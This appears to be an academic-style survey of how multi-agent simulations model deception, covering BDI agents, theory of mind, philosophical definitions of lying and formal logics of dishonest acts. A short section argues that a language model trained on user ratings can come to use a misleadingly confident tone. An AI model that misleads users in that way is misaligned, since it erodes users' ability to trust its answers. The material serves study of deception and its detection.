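# Modelling deception with multi-agent systems: methods from computer science, philosophy, psychology, ethics and intelligence analysis

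## What a model of deception contains and what each discipline supplies

A multi-agent model of deception is a computer model in which some agents, the deceivers, try to give other agents, the targets, false beliefs. An agent is a person or program that holds information, has goals and acts on them. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact in a shared environment, usually simulated on a computer. The modeller decides what each agent knows at the start, what it wants, what it can say, and how its beliefs change when another agent tells it something, then runs the system and records what each agent ends up believing.

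### Agents with beliefs and goals

Computer scientists disagree about exactly what an agent is, but Jennings and Wooldridge expect most researchers to accept their definition of an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act there without direct human intervention to meet its design objectives. Their earlier survey, *Intelligent agents* (1995), lists four properties of agents: they control their own actions (autonomy), exchange messages with other agents (social ability), respond to changes around them (reactivity) and take the initiative in pursuit of goals (pro-activeness). Deception depends above all on social ability and pro-activeness, because a deceiver sends a message to affect someone else. A broken thermometer also gives people false beliefs, but it doesn't deceive them because it has neither of these properties.

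Many models of deception use belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that store their beliefs, goals and chosen plans explicitly, so that a person can read them. "Belief" here does not imply consciousness. A program believes that it is raining if its list of beliefs includes the statement "it is raining" and it uses that statement to choose what to do. For about 30 years, the BDI model has been the basis of much of the research on agents that reason with symbols, according to a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan.

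Sarkadi (2018), in *Deception*, uses an example to explain why a model should store agents' beliefs and goals as well as their behaviour. A person who hates tea and likes coffee wants a friend to think the opposite, and so drinks tea every day in the friend's company. The friend sees only this behaviour and reasonably concludes that the person likes tea. A model that recorded only behaviour would repeat the friend's mistake, because the hidden intention is what makes the case deceptive. This is a good argument for including intentions in a model, but it helps less with catching deceivers in the field, where investigators usually have behaviour and little else.

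The same argument applies to language-model agents, whose decisions and messages come from a large language model. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that such an agent can give a plausible account of a person's intentions without keeping a consistent model of them or revising it properly when new evidence arrives. They suggest using the language model to propose interpretations of what people say, and an explicit record in the BDI tradition to store each interpretation with its evidence and uncertainty.

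### The northern attack

In a small military example, a deceiver wants an enemy intelligence analyst to believe N, "the attack will come in the north". The analyst already accepts the rule "if E, then N", where E is "the bridging equipment has moved north". The deceiver believes that E and N are both false. When the analyst asks about the equipment, the deceiver can say that E is true or deny it.

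The set-up comes from Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, who use abstract symbols in place of bridges and attacks. Each agent starts with the following contents:

| | Deceiver | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | E is false; N is false | If E, then N; no view on E |
| Goal | That the analyst believe N | To find out whether E is true |
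| Possible actions | Say E; deny E | Ask about E |
| Beliefs about the other agent | The analyst accepts "if E, then N" | The deceiver knows whether E is true |

Suppose the deceiver says E. An analyst who trusts the answer adds E to their beliefs, combines it with "if E, then N", and concludes N, even though the deceiver never mentioned an attack. Now suppose the deceiver denies E. Nothing about N follows, because the rule only covers the case where E is true. The attack could still come in the north with the equipment parked in the south, but the analyst has no reason to believe N, so the deceiver's goal fails.

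The deception depends on the step from "the source said E" to "E". *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Firozabadi, 1999) reports that Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Andrew Jones argued at a 1998 workshop that deception can succeed only if the victim trusts the deceiver with respect to the act in question. On their analysis, the deceiver sends a message and the target takes it as sufficient evidence. If the deceiver misjudges the target's trust, the attempt fails. Distrust can also mislead the target. An analyst who thinks the source is a liar, and so believes the opposite of every answer, would conclude from an honest denial of E that E is true, and still arrive at N. *Deception* uses this kind of case to show that a deceiver need not lie.

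### Theory of mind

The bottom row of the table covers each agent's theory of mind, its ability to represent what another agent believes and wants. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978. Developmental psychologists study this ability with false-belief tests. A child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room, sees another person move the toy, and then has to say where the first person will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" has represented a belief that the child knows to be false. A deceiver must also cause another agent to hold such a belief.

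Psychologists have offered two accounts of how people reason about other minds. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a small theory of what the other person believes and wants. According to simulation theory, they put themselves in the other person's place and see what they would then think. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers increasingly combine the two, and a program can easily do the same. The deceiver in the northern attack starts with a stored statement, "the analyst accepts 'if E, then N'", which is the theory-theory part. It then simulates the analyst by supposing that it says E, adding E to the analyst's beliefs, and working out what the analyst would conclude. A BDI deceiver chooses its answer using a more elaborate version of this simulation.

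Theories of mind can nest. "The analyst believes E" is a first-order attribution, "the analyst believes that I believe E" is second-order, and a suspicious analyst may reason at the third order. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses the term "depth of mentalising" for how far an agent can reason recursively in this way. The deceiver in the northern attack needs only first-order reasoning, as long as the analyst does not wonder why the source is being so helpful.

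Sarkadi and colleagues treat theory of mind as a precondition for deception. If an agent knows nothing about the target's beliefs and answers at random, and the target happens to infer something false, they attribute the result to chance rather than deception. Their conclusion depends on defining deception as intentional, and some philosophers reject that definition.

### One conversation or a whole population

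The northern attack is a model of a conversation. It tracks what two agents say, what each then believes, and the reasoning behind those beliefs. Other models leave out the reasoning and are used to study how common deception becomes when many agents interact over a long period. Sarkadi calls the first kind interaction models and the second descriptive models. A descriptive model needs the costs and benefits of communicating and a way to compute the state of the whole system from one moment to the next, but it doesn't need to represent how an agent composes a sentence.

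As a toy example, suppose that many sources report to many analysts. A source gains 3 points for a successful lie, loses 5 for a lie that an analyst catches, and gets 0 for honesty. If analysts catch a share *p* of all lies, lying earns on average 3(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 3 − 8*p* points. Lying therefore earns more than honesty as long as *p* is below 3/8, or 37.5%. If sources copy whatever has earned others the most points, lying will spread below that threshold and decline above it. This model leaves out the agents' beliefs about bridges, but it shows when lying will spread through a population, which the two-agent model cannot do.

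The calculation, in turn, doesn't explain why a particular analyst believed a particular story. It also takes *p* as given, although the share of lies that analysts catch must depend on how they and the deceivers reason. Some models therefore join the levels. In Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, societies of agents with different levels of theory of mind play a game of deceiving and investigating under evolutionary pressure.

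### What the models are for

One use of a model is to explain a past deception. *Deception* proposes formalising scenarios from historical deceptions and simulating what happens when deceivers meet agents that try to detect them. Historians and intelligence analysts want to know what caused a deception and what could have prevented it, and a simulation lets them change one thing and run the case again. In the model above, the analyst would not have concluded N if the source had refused to answer. Whether this is also true of the real analyst depends on whether the modeller has put the right beliefs into the table, which running the simulation again cannot establish.

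Predicting the effect of a rule requires more from a model. If an army required its analysts to find a second, independent source before accepting E, a modeller could run the system with and without the rule, but the result would be only as good as the input values. Sarkadi and colleagues, for example, give their agents degrees of trust, communicative skill and confidence, but deliberately provide no method for computing these values. Such a model shows what would follow at each level of trust, but not which level is typical of real analysts. Mirsky and colleagues similarly say that users of formal tools for handling strategic deception, including models of whole societies, have to check the assumptions about what agents want, know and can do.

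A third group of modellers wants to train or test a detector. Simulation suits this purpose because the modeller knows which agents set out to deceive, whereas the best deceptions in real life may never be discovered. However, the detector may learn the habits of one programmer's deceivers and fail against anyone else's. In *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021) observe that studies of simulated military operations have typically left out explicit models of deception, even though deception is nearly universal in warfare. They propose a planning model that researchers could use to study and explain deceptive behaviour and to discover new forms of it.

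Finally, a model can help intelligence analysts. They use a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, scoring each piece of evidence against every rival hypothesis and favouring the hypothesis that the evidence contradicts least. Sarkadi reports that analysts find such methods tedious and mentally demanding, and hopes software could do some of the work.

### Where the work came from

Deception entered artificial intelligence with one of its founding papers, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which describes a party game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The woman tries to help, while the man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, so the machine's task in the original imitation game is to cause a false belief. De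 Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003), in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, built a simulation tool for deceiving agents and applied it to this game.

By then a research community had begun to form around trust. The 1998 workshop "Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies", held in Minneapolis, drew computer scientists, game theorists, psychologists and legal scholars, among others. One of its organisers, Cristiano Castelfranchi, expected computers to deceive on purpose, often for respectable reasons. His *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* mentions databases that give cover stories to unauthorised users and bidding programs that hide how much their owners would pay. Castelfranchi and Tan (2001) then edited a volume of workshop papers, *Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*. Coelho reviewed the book in *Trust in Virtual Societies*, called trust its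 operative word, and complained of finding no record of what the participants had agreed. Deception continued to receive less attention than trust. Castelfranchi and Tan (2002), in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, remarked that there were several theories of trust and fewer of deception. Sarkadi counted AI publications from 2000 to the start of 2022 and found 10,493 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract and 1,480 that mentioned deception.

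Meetings devoted to deception itself came later. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a symposium on "Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines" in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2015, a sequel to a 2013 meeting at the University of Maryland. The programme, preserved in AAAI's *Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines*, ranged from a formal account of deception to a fraud-detecting agent. According to the organisers' report in Ahmed, Bello and colleagues (2016), *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports*, participants seemed to agree unanimously that some deception is permissible, even desirable, in war and espionage, but they disagreed about whether machines can deceive. A then-recent US Defense Department manual had treated autonomous systems as weapons, which cannot have obligations. If deception always violates a norm, this would imply that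 only human beings can deceive, and the closing panel debated that point. Two online workshops on deceptive AI followed in 2020 and 2021. Their proceedings, Sarkadi, Wright and colleagues (2021), *Deceptive AI*, contain 12 papers from 16 submissions, grouped into conceptual, agent-based, logic-based and machine-learning work.

### The steps and the disciplines behind them

The organisers of the 2021 workshop opened their call for papers, EasyChair's *DeceptAI2021*, with the admission that "there is no dominant theory of deception". Researchers had treated its components separately and sometimes reached contradictory findings. A modeller therefore has to borrow, and the loans come from different places at different steps:

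| Step | Main source of help | The question in the northern attack |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a definition | Philosophy | Does it count as deception if the analyst reaches N by accident? |
| Write the definition formally | Logic, computer science | How can a program check that the analyst believes N? |
| Set the agents' traits | Psychology, communication research | How readily does the analyst believe a source? |
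| Program the deceiver | Computer science, psychology | Which answer will lead the analyst to N? |
| Program a wary target | Computer science, intelligence practice | Will the analyst check the story, or pretend to believe it? |
| Scale up to a population | Economics, evolutionary game theory | How common do false reports become among many sources? |
| Test for deception | Intelligence analysis | Which evidence would count against a northern attack? |
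| Explain the result | Argumentation research, intelligence analysis | What chain of events brought the analyst to N? |
| Judge the model | Ethics | Who could use the deceiver, and against whom? |

Few existing models cover everything in the table. In a survey, Sarkadi finds that most earlier work captures one aspect of deception at the expense of others. Logical models precisely separate lying from other forms of dishonesty but do not represent degrees of trust. Models of strategy identify the best move in a well-defined game but do not explain how the agents' knowledge changes. Sarkadi regards this as a weakness of the field and proposes a common framework, DAMAS, to combine these aspects.

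However, a modeller sometimes needs a narrow model. Two short lists of beliefs and one inference can show how a remark about bridges produces a belief about an attack, and a thousand extra agents would make that harder to see. There is more reason to join the pieces when a question crosses levels, as when an army wants to know how a new rule on checking sources will change what each deceiver decides to say.

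## Deciding what counts as deception

Suppose a modeller runs the northern attack a thousand times and wants to know how many runs ended in deception. The program can't count them until the modeller chooses a definition of deception. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out 17 definitions of lying and seven of deceiving.

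On the traditional definitions, a liar makes a statement to another person while believing it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. The statement is a lie even if the person doesn't believe it. A deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false. Deception therefore requires that the person end up with the false belief, but the deceiver can cause it without making a statement.

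### Variants of the northern attack

In the original example, the source says that the bridging equipment has moved north (E) while believing that it hasn't, and the analyst comes to expect a northern attack (N). The source has lied to the analyst and deceived them. If the analyst throws the report away, the source has still lied but deceived nobody. If the source says nothing and parks inflatable bridges beside a northern road for the analyst's drones to photograph, the source deceives without lying.

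A lie can even be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who believes his comrade is elsewhere tells his interrogators that the man is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. Similarly, if the equipment went north overnight without the source's knowledge, the source who says E is lying with a true statement, and the analyst still ends up wrong about the attack. A program that looks for lies therefore has to compare each statement with what the speaker believes rather than with the facts.

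Now suppose the army really has moved its bridging equipment north as a decoy, and the source knows this. The source tells the truth about E, the analyst infers N, and N is false. Philosophers call this paltering, which means deceiving by saying true things. Sarkadi and colleagues mention that in their model, too, a deceiver who believed E could attempt to deceive by telling the truth. But their deceiver also accepts the rule "if E, then N", so a deceiver who believed E would have to conclude that the attack really was coming in the north. To model the decoy, the programmer also has to delete the rule from the deceiver's own beliefs and keep it in the deceiver's picture of the analyst.

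An honest quartermaster who saw the equipment leave and knows nothing of the plan might give the analyst the same report. Many philosophers would say the quartermaster misled the analyst but didn't deceive them, because they use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not.

Withholding information is harder to classify. If the source refuses to answer, the analyst doesn't know where the equipment is, but has no false belief about it. Mahon compares this to not knowing the capital of Estonia, which is different from thinking that it is Riga. But a source can also deceive by staying silent. If the source has promised to call whenever the equipment is in the south, then by not calling while it is there, the source can make the analyst believe that it has moved. This is a lie, because the two agreed beforehand what silence would mean, which makes it equivalent to a statement.

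Finally, imagine a source who has never been near the front, is paid per report, and writes that the equipment has moved north because northern reports sell. Harry Frankfurt calls this bullshit, meaning statements made without regard to whether they are true. In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, Caminada applies Frankfurt's idea to multi-agent systems, defining a liar as an agent who knows that the statement is untrue and a bullshitter as one who has no proper knowledge to support it. This definition is easier to program than Frankfurt's, since a program can look up whether an agent has any information about E, whereas regard for the truth would need its own representation. A source who knows where the equipment is, but would have written the same report wherever it was, is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense but not in Caminada's.

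Whether bullshit can deceive depends on a detail of the definition. The paid source doesn't believe that E is false, so the traditional definition of deceiving doesn't apply. Thomas Carson has a broader definition, on which it is enough that the deceiver does not believe the statement to be true. It covers someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe and persuades another person to cross it, when the bridge is in fact dangerous. It would also cover the paid source. (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, in *A formal account of dishonesty*, give lies, bullshit, withholding and half-truths separate definitions in logic.)

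### Eight ways to deceive

In 1977 Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a much wider definition. They distinguished four changes in the target's beliefs, and held that a deceiver can bring about each one by doing something (commission) or by letting it happen (omission). That makes eight ways of deceiving, which look like this in the northern attack:

| What happens to the analyst | By commission | By omission |
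|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | The source says E, and the analyst concludes N | The source watches the analyst read a mistaken news story about a northern attack and doesn't correct it |
| Keeps a false belief | The analyst begins to doubt N, and the source says E to remove the doubt | The analyst already believes N, and the source leaves it at that |
| Loses a true belief | The source talks the analyst out of a correct belief that the attack will come in the south | The analyst is about to forget a correct report, and the source doesn't remind them |
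| Fails to gain a true belief | The source hides a photograph of the equipment in the south | The source never mentions that the photograph exists |

The model by Sarkadi and colleagues covers only the top case in the commission column, because it assumes that the target starts with no view about the conclusion and that the deceiver acts by answering a question. Plenty of real deception consists of maintaining an existing false belief. To study it, a modeller needs a target who already believes N and might stop believing it.

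Mahon's own definition is much narrower than Chisholm and Feehan's. It requires a deceiver to intentionally cause another person to have or keep a false belief, which the deceiver believes is false, by bringing about evidence on which the person bases that belief. Only the top two cases in the commission column meet this definition. Mahon argues that the bottom two rows describe ignorance rather than deception, since the target does not end up with a false belief. Sarkadi credits the eight-part definition to Mahon as well as to Chisholm and Feehan, but Mahon only reports it. A modeller who took it for Mahon's view would count as deception six kinds of case that his definition excludes.

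The requirement about evidence matters more in a simulation than in ordinary life. Mahon's entry contrasts two ways of making someone believe that there are vampires in England. Writing a book that purports to prove it is deception, but operating on the person's brain is not. Few human deceivers can do the second, but a programmer can easily let the deceiver in a simulation write N directly into the analyst's list of beliefs. The deceiver would then succeed every time, and we would learn nothing about how the analyst weighs reports.

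### Lies that fool nobody

Carson also denies that liars must intend to deceive. He imagines a college dean who never punishes a student for cheating unless the student confesses. A guilty student who knows that the dean knows the truth says he didn't cheat. He doesn't intend the dean to believe him, but he seems to be lying. Roy Sorensen calls such statements bald-faced lies. One of his examples is a servant who tells an unwanted caller that the piano music on the line is only the servant dusting the keys. In the northern attack, a source who would lose their pay by admitting the truth might keep insisting that the equipment has moved, even while the analyst holds up a photograph of it in the south.

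If a statement can be a lie without intent to deceive, something else has to separate lies from jokes and irony. Carson proposes that liars warrant what they say, meaning that they guarantee its truth. Sorensen objects that nobody can guarantee a statement that everyone present knows to be false, and defines lying as asserting what one doesn't believe. He counts a statement as an assertion if someone who had heard nothing else might believe it. Don Fallis holds that a liar says something they believe to be false and intends to break the conversational rule against communicating falsehoods. Under this definition, Mark Antony isn't lying when he calls Brutus an honourable man, because he means to communicate the opposite.

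Defenders of the traditional view have several replies. Jörg Meibauer argues that the student does intend to deceive. Jennifer Lackey agrees with Carson that the student needn't want anyone to believe him, but holds that he is still being deceptive because he is concealing information. Fallis rejects that argument. Jessica Keiser argues that bald-faced statements are not assertions, so they are not lies on Sorensen's own account. *Lying and Deception* argues that philosophers were wrong to drop the intent to deceive from the definition of lying, partly because they can no longer explain some moral features of lying.

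Carson's definition also has a problem with his own example of the student and the dean. He objects that, under Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying, a notorious liar cannot lie to people who he knows distrust him. But he also says that two cynical negotiators who expect each other to misstate their limits are not warranting what they say, and so are not lying. Mahon points out that the same reasoning seems to imply that the student is not lying either, because he knows that the dean doesn't believe him.

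The student's case is still hard to explain away. Unlike a servant's "Madam is not at home", his denial is not a euphemism, and it works because the dean treats it as a denial. But the dispute matters less to a modeller than its length suggests, because a bald-faced lie leaves no one with a new false belief and so adds nothing to a count of deceptions. The dispute does matter in a model where lying itself is punished, such as one where agents testify under oath. Such a model should record a lie whenever an agent asserts what it believes to be false, and store the agent's intentions separately.

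### Does deception need an intention?

Chisholm and Feehan also allow unintentional deception. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. By Chisholm and Feehan's definition, Steffi has deceived Paul. Many philosophers find that unacceptable and require an intention to deceive, which separates deception neatly from error.

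Fireflies are the standard problem case for the requirement that deception be intentional. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, although fireflies presumably have no intentions. In *Deception: A Functional Account*, Artiga and Paternotte (2018) argue that requiring intentions excludes the firefly, but merely dropping the requirement makes every error count as deception.

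Brian Skyrms replaced intentions with costs and benefits. In his theory, a signal *m* carries information about a possible state of the world *q* to the extent that it changes the probability of *q*:

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*)]

The information a signal carries about a proposition *q* is positive if the signal makes *q* more likely and negative if it makes *q* less likely. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. It is deceptive if it also belongs to a type that senders systematically use in ways that benefit them and harm the receiver.

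The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example with invented firefly species. A male approaches a patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash raises the probability of a mate to 1. When a mutant predator copies the flash, it gives the male log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information in favour of a falsehood, and he becomes certain of a mate that isn't there. The flash is deceptive because the predator gains and the male dies.

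Over many generations, however, the males may adapt. If mates and predators now always flash, a male that sees a flash should assign a probability of 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. A predator's flash then doubles the probability of the true state, from 1/6 to 1/3. Fallis and Peter Lewis accept that the flash is therefore no longer misleading. One reader of the essay replied that the flash also doubles the probability of a mate, from 1/3 to 2/3, and that this increase draws the male in. Since Skyrms's test covers every state, the predator's flash still carries misinformation. But so does an honest mate's flash, because it raises the probability of a predator that isn't there. Only the conditions about benefit and harm distinguish the predator's flash from the mate's.

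Artiga and Paternotte want to drop those conditions. People tell white lies that help the listener, and even lies that harm the speaker, and these are still deceptive. They also object that some deceivers send no signal, such as an insect that looks like a twig. They propose that something is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep information from them, and it succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but pumping is its function because that is why hearts exist. Similarly, the firefly's flash exists because it misleads males. A lie has the same kind of function because the speaker chose it to mislead, so one definition covers both the flash and the lie.

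Artiga and Paternotte admit that they found no real cases of animal deception that benefit the target or harm the deceiver, so they had to invent examples. Their best evidence against Skyrms therefore comes from human lies, which a definition based on intention handles equally well. The functional account adds a way to treat people, monkeys and fireflies alike without settling which of them have intentions.

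Whether a definition requires an intention to deceive or a misleading function, it excludes honest mistakes. If a source misreads a photograph and sincerely reports E, the source has no intention to deceive and the report has no misleading function. Similarly, a monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator causes a false belief, but the call's function isn't to mislead, since alarm calls exist because they are usually right. Skyrms's definition also excludes the source's mistake, provided that such mistakes don't systematically benefit those who make them. Only Chisholm and Feehan's definition counts the source's mistake as deception.

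The two sides disagree about designs that mislead without anyone intending it. Suppose headquarters uses a program to word its intelligence reports, and the program keeps whichever wordings get the quickest response. After some months it has dropped the word "unconfirmed", and analysts now trust rumours. Nobody intended this, so it isn't deception under a definition that requires intention. On the functional account, the new wording is deceptive if it survived because it misleads, which would be the case if analysts responded faster because they took rumours for facts. If they responded faster only because the reports were shorter, their false beliefs are a side effect and the wording isn't deceptive.

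Such a history takes time to build up, which is a problem for the functional account. The first firefly to copy the mating flash did so because of a mutation, and its flash did not yet have a misleading function. Artiga and Paternotte accept a similar result when a mutation suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal, which they compare to a collective error. They concede that there is no principled way to say how much recent history a function needs. In an evolutionary simulation, the modeller would have to choose the generation at which errors become deceptions.

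Functional accounts of deception have gained ground in recent philosophy. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) holds that certain human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends it. The preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) says that the book was going to treat deception as a kind of manipulation, until arguments by Fallis and by Artiga and Paternotte changed the author's mind. *Deception as Mimicry* refines the theory in reply to objections published in 2019 and 2021, and argues that game theorists have focused too narrowly on signals when looking for deception.

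The word "functional" can be misleading in the modelling literature. Sarkadi cites Artiga and Paternotte in support of what he calls a functional definition, but his own definition begins "The intentional process of an agent", so it would exclude the firefly.

### Whether language models can lie

When a person believes a language model's false answer, the model has lied under the traditional definition only if it believed the answer was false and meant the person to accept it. Sarkadi (2024) distinguishes fully autonomous deceptive agents from "clueless" stochastic parrots, which produce sentences without understanding what they mean in context. A fully autonomous deceptive agent must reason about how its messages change other minds and have deceptive motives. A modeller can look for both, but fluent answers alone cannot show that a particular model has them.

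For a system with no beliefs, "bullshit" may seem the better word, since the system produces text without regard to truth. One could object that only something that can care about the truth can disregard it. Caminada's definition avoids this objection because it depends only on whether the speaker has knowledge to support the statement. By that definition, a model might be bullshitting when it describes an obscure village it has no knowledge of, but simply wrong when it makes a mistake about Paris, a city it has knowledge of.

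Some definitions of lying fit language models surprisingly well when read literally. One version of Carson's requires a false statement that the speaker doesn't believe to be true, made in a setting where the speaker guarantees its truth and doesn't believe they are not guaranteeing it. A system with no beliefs doesn't believe its statements to be true, and if the company that runs it presents it as a reliable source of facts, its statements arguably carry that guarantee. Its false statements would then count as lies if Carson's definition didn't require the speaker to be a person. The traditional definition requires the speaker to take the listener to be a person, so nobody can lie to something they take to be a robot. Read strictly, this would rule out lies between the programs in a simulation, so modellers have to replace "person" with "agent".

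On the functional account, a language model can deceive without having beliefs or intentions. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on why the model gives it. Suppose developers train a model on users' ratings, and users rate confident answers highly even when the answers are wrong. If the training strengthens a confident tone because it leads users to overestimate what the model knows, the tone has the function of misleading them. A wrong date caused by a gap in the training data has no such function and is an error. Two models could therefore give the same false answer, one deceptively and the other by mistake, and a transcript would not show the difference.

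### What each definition counts

Whether a run of a model counts as deception can depend on the definition used. In some runs of the model by Sarkadi and colleagues, the deceiver expects a lie to fail and so truthfully denies E, but the analyst distrusts the deceiver and concludes N anyway. The paper defines deception as an intention, which would exclude these runs because the deceiver had given up the attempt. It separately defines successful deception by the outcome, as the target reaching a false conclusion that the deceiver wants. These runs meet that second definition, and the paper labels them "unintended deception".

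The definitions give these answers for the main cases:

| Case | Mahon | Chisholm and Feehan | Skyrms | Artiga and Paternotte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie that the analyst believes | Yes | Yes | Only if such lies systematically benefit the source and harm the analyst | Yes |
| A true report about a decoy | Yes | Yes | On the same condition | Yes |
| Deliberate silence that leaves a false belief in place | No, unless the silence serves as evidence | Yes | Only if silence counts as a signal | Yes, if its function is to keep information from the analyst |
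| An honest mistake | No | Yes | No | No |
| The firefly's false flash | No | No, since it covers only persons | Yes | Yes |
| The program that drops "unconfirmed" | No | Yes, by its designers | Only if the wording systematically pays the sender and harms analysts | Only if the wording survives because it misleads |

Some of this choice can wait until after the simulation has run. If the program records what each agent said, believed and was trying to achieve, and what the target believed before and after, the modeller can apply several definitions to the same runs and see whether the conclusions change. Definitions based on function are the exception, because a record of one conversation doesn't show why a behaviour exists. The modeller can test that by rerunning the whole history with targets that the behaviour cannot fool. If the report-writing program still drops "unconfirmed" when every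 analyst checks the status of a report separately, the omission did not persist because it misled them.

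## Writing the definition in logic or as a causal game

A program can count deceptions only if it can look up or calculate every term in the definition. Formulas in logic suit agents with stored beliefs, such as BDI agents, because the program can look up whether the source believes the equipment is in the south. Causal games suit agents without stored beliefs, such as trained neural networks, where the modeller has to infer beliefs from behaviour.

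### Formulas for dishonest acts

Logicians write Bₛ E for "the source believes E" and Bₐ E for "the analyst believes E". The sign ¬ means "not". Bₛ ¬E means the source believes the equipment has not moved north. ¬Bₛ E means only that the source doesn't believe it has moved north, which is also true if the source has no idea where the equipment is. Belief operators can nest, so Bₛ Bₐ E means the source believes that the analyst believes E.

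In the usual interpretation, an agent believes a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. At the start of the northern attack, the analyst considers it possible that the equipment has moved and possible that it hasn't, and so believes neither E nor ¬E.

Sakama and colleagues add an operator I for intention and an operator C for communication. Cₛₐ E means that the source communicates E to the analyst. With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "brings it about that", their main formulas look like this:

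| Act | Formula | In the northern attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Cₛₐ E ∧ Bₛ ¬E ∧ Iₛ Bₐ E | The source reports E, believes it is false and wants the analyst to believe it |
| Bullshit | Cₛₐ E ∧ ¬Bₛ E ∧ ¬Bₛ ¬E | The source who is paid per report sends in E with no view on whether it is true |
| Withholding ¬E | ¬Cₛₐ ¬E ∧ Bₛ ¬E ∧ Iₛ ¬Bₐ ¬E | The source believes the equipment is still in the south, keeps quiet and wants the analyst not to realise |
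| Deception by lying | (Lie) ⇒ Bₐ E | The source's lie makes the analyst believe E |

Only the last formula depends on what the analyst ends up believing, so a program can apply the others before anyone reads the report.

The source's real aim in the northern attack is N, the false belief about the attack. For such cases the paper defines a lie with an objective, where → means "if … then":

Iₛ Bₐ N ∧ ¬Bₛ Bₐ N ∧ Bₛ Bₐ (E → N) ∧ Bₛ ¬E ∧ Cₛₐ E

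The source wants the analyst to believe N and doesn't think the analyst believes it yet. The source also thinks the analyst accepts "if E, then N". The source believes E is false but says it, and need not care whether the analyst believes E. Similarly, a woman who tells a telephone salesman that she has something on the stove wants him to believe that she can't talk, and need not care whether he believes her about the stove.

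The formula for deception by lying doesn't require E to be false. If E happens to be true, the lie gives the analyst a true belief about the equipment, but the formula still counts this as deception. Sakama and colleagues offer the formula only as an informal sketch, and a modeller can fix this by adding ¬E. To count false beliefs about the attack, the modeller would also need a version in which the lie with an objective brings about Bₐ N while N is false.

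Writing the definitions in logic makes it possible to prove how they relate. One result is that if a speaker says something and intends the listener to believe it, the statement is either sincere, a lie or bullshit, and only one of these. Another is that everyone who lies about E also withholds ¬E, because a speaker can't say E and ¬E at the same moment, and a speaker who intends the listener to believe E also intends the listener not to believe ¬E. A program that counts lies and withholdings separately will therefore count every lie twice.

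Bullshit is less predictable, because statements that are each bullshit can together form a lie. Suppose a source knows that only one of two bridges survives but not which one, and reports, "The east bridge is intact. The west bridge is intact." Each sentence is bullshit, since the source has no belief about whether that particular bridge is intact. But the source believes that the two sentences are not both true, so the report as a whole is a lie if the source wants the analyst to believe it. A program that checks one sentence at a time would miss the lie.

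The paper also ranks the acts from worst to mildest as lying, bullshitting, withholding and telling half-truths (its term for paltering). It recommends that agents use the mildest act that achieves their goal. If an agent follows this advice, catching it in a lie shows that it would also do the other three, but catching it in a half-truth doesn't show that it would lie. But a deceiver that finds lies easier to compose than half-truths has no reason to follow the ranking.

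All of these formulas assume that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In them, an analyst who believes E and "if E, then N" automatically believes N. A real analyst might never draw that conclusion, so a model of overworked analysts would have to make the inference a separate step that can fail.

### How a lie changes the listener's beliefs

Sakama and colleagues' logic doesn't describe how hearing the report changes the analyst's beliefs. Dynamic logics do this by treating an announcement as an operation on beliefs. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, requires only that a liar believe the statement is false. He leaves out the intention to deceive, which simplifies the calculation but also counts actors as lying when they say lines they believe are false.

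Suppose the analyst considers two situations possible. Either the equipment is in the north and the source believes so, or it is in the south and the source believes that. When the source says that the equipment is in the north (E), the analyst discards every situation in which the source doesn't believe E. Only the northern situation remains, so the analyst now believes E and believes that the source is sincere, although the southern situation is the actual one. The source's own beliefs don't change.

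A harder case arises if the analyst has already seen a photograph of the equipment in the south and believes ¬E. Van Ditmarsch (2014), in *Dynamics of lying*, distinguishes three kinds of listener:

| Listener | With no view on E, hears E | Already believes ¬E, hears E |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes E | Believes E and ¬E |
| Sceptical | Believes E | Still believes ¬E |
| Revising | Believes E | Gives up ¬E and believes E |

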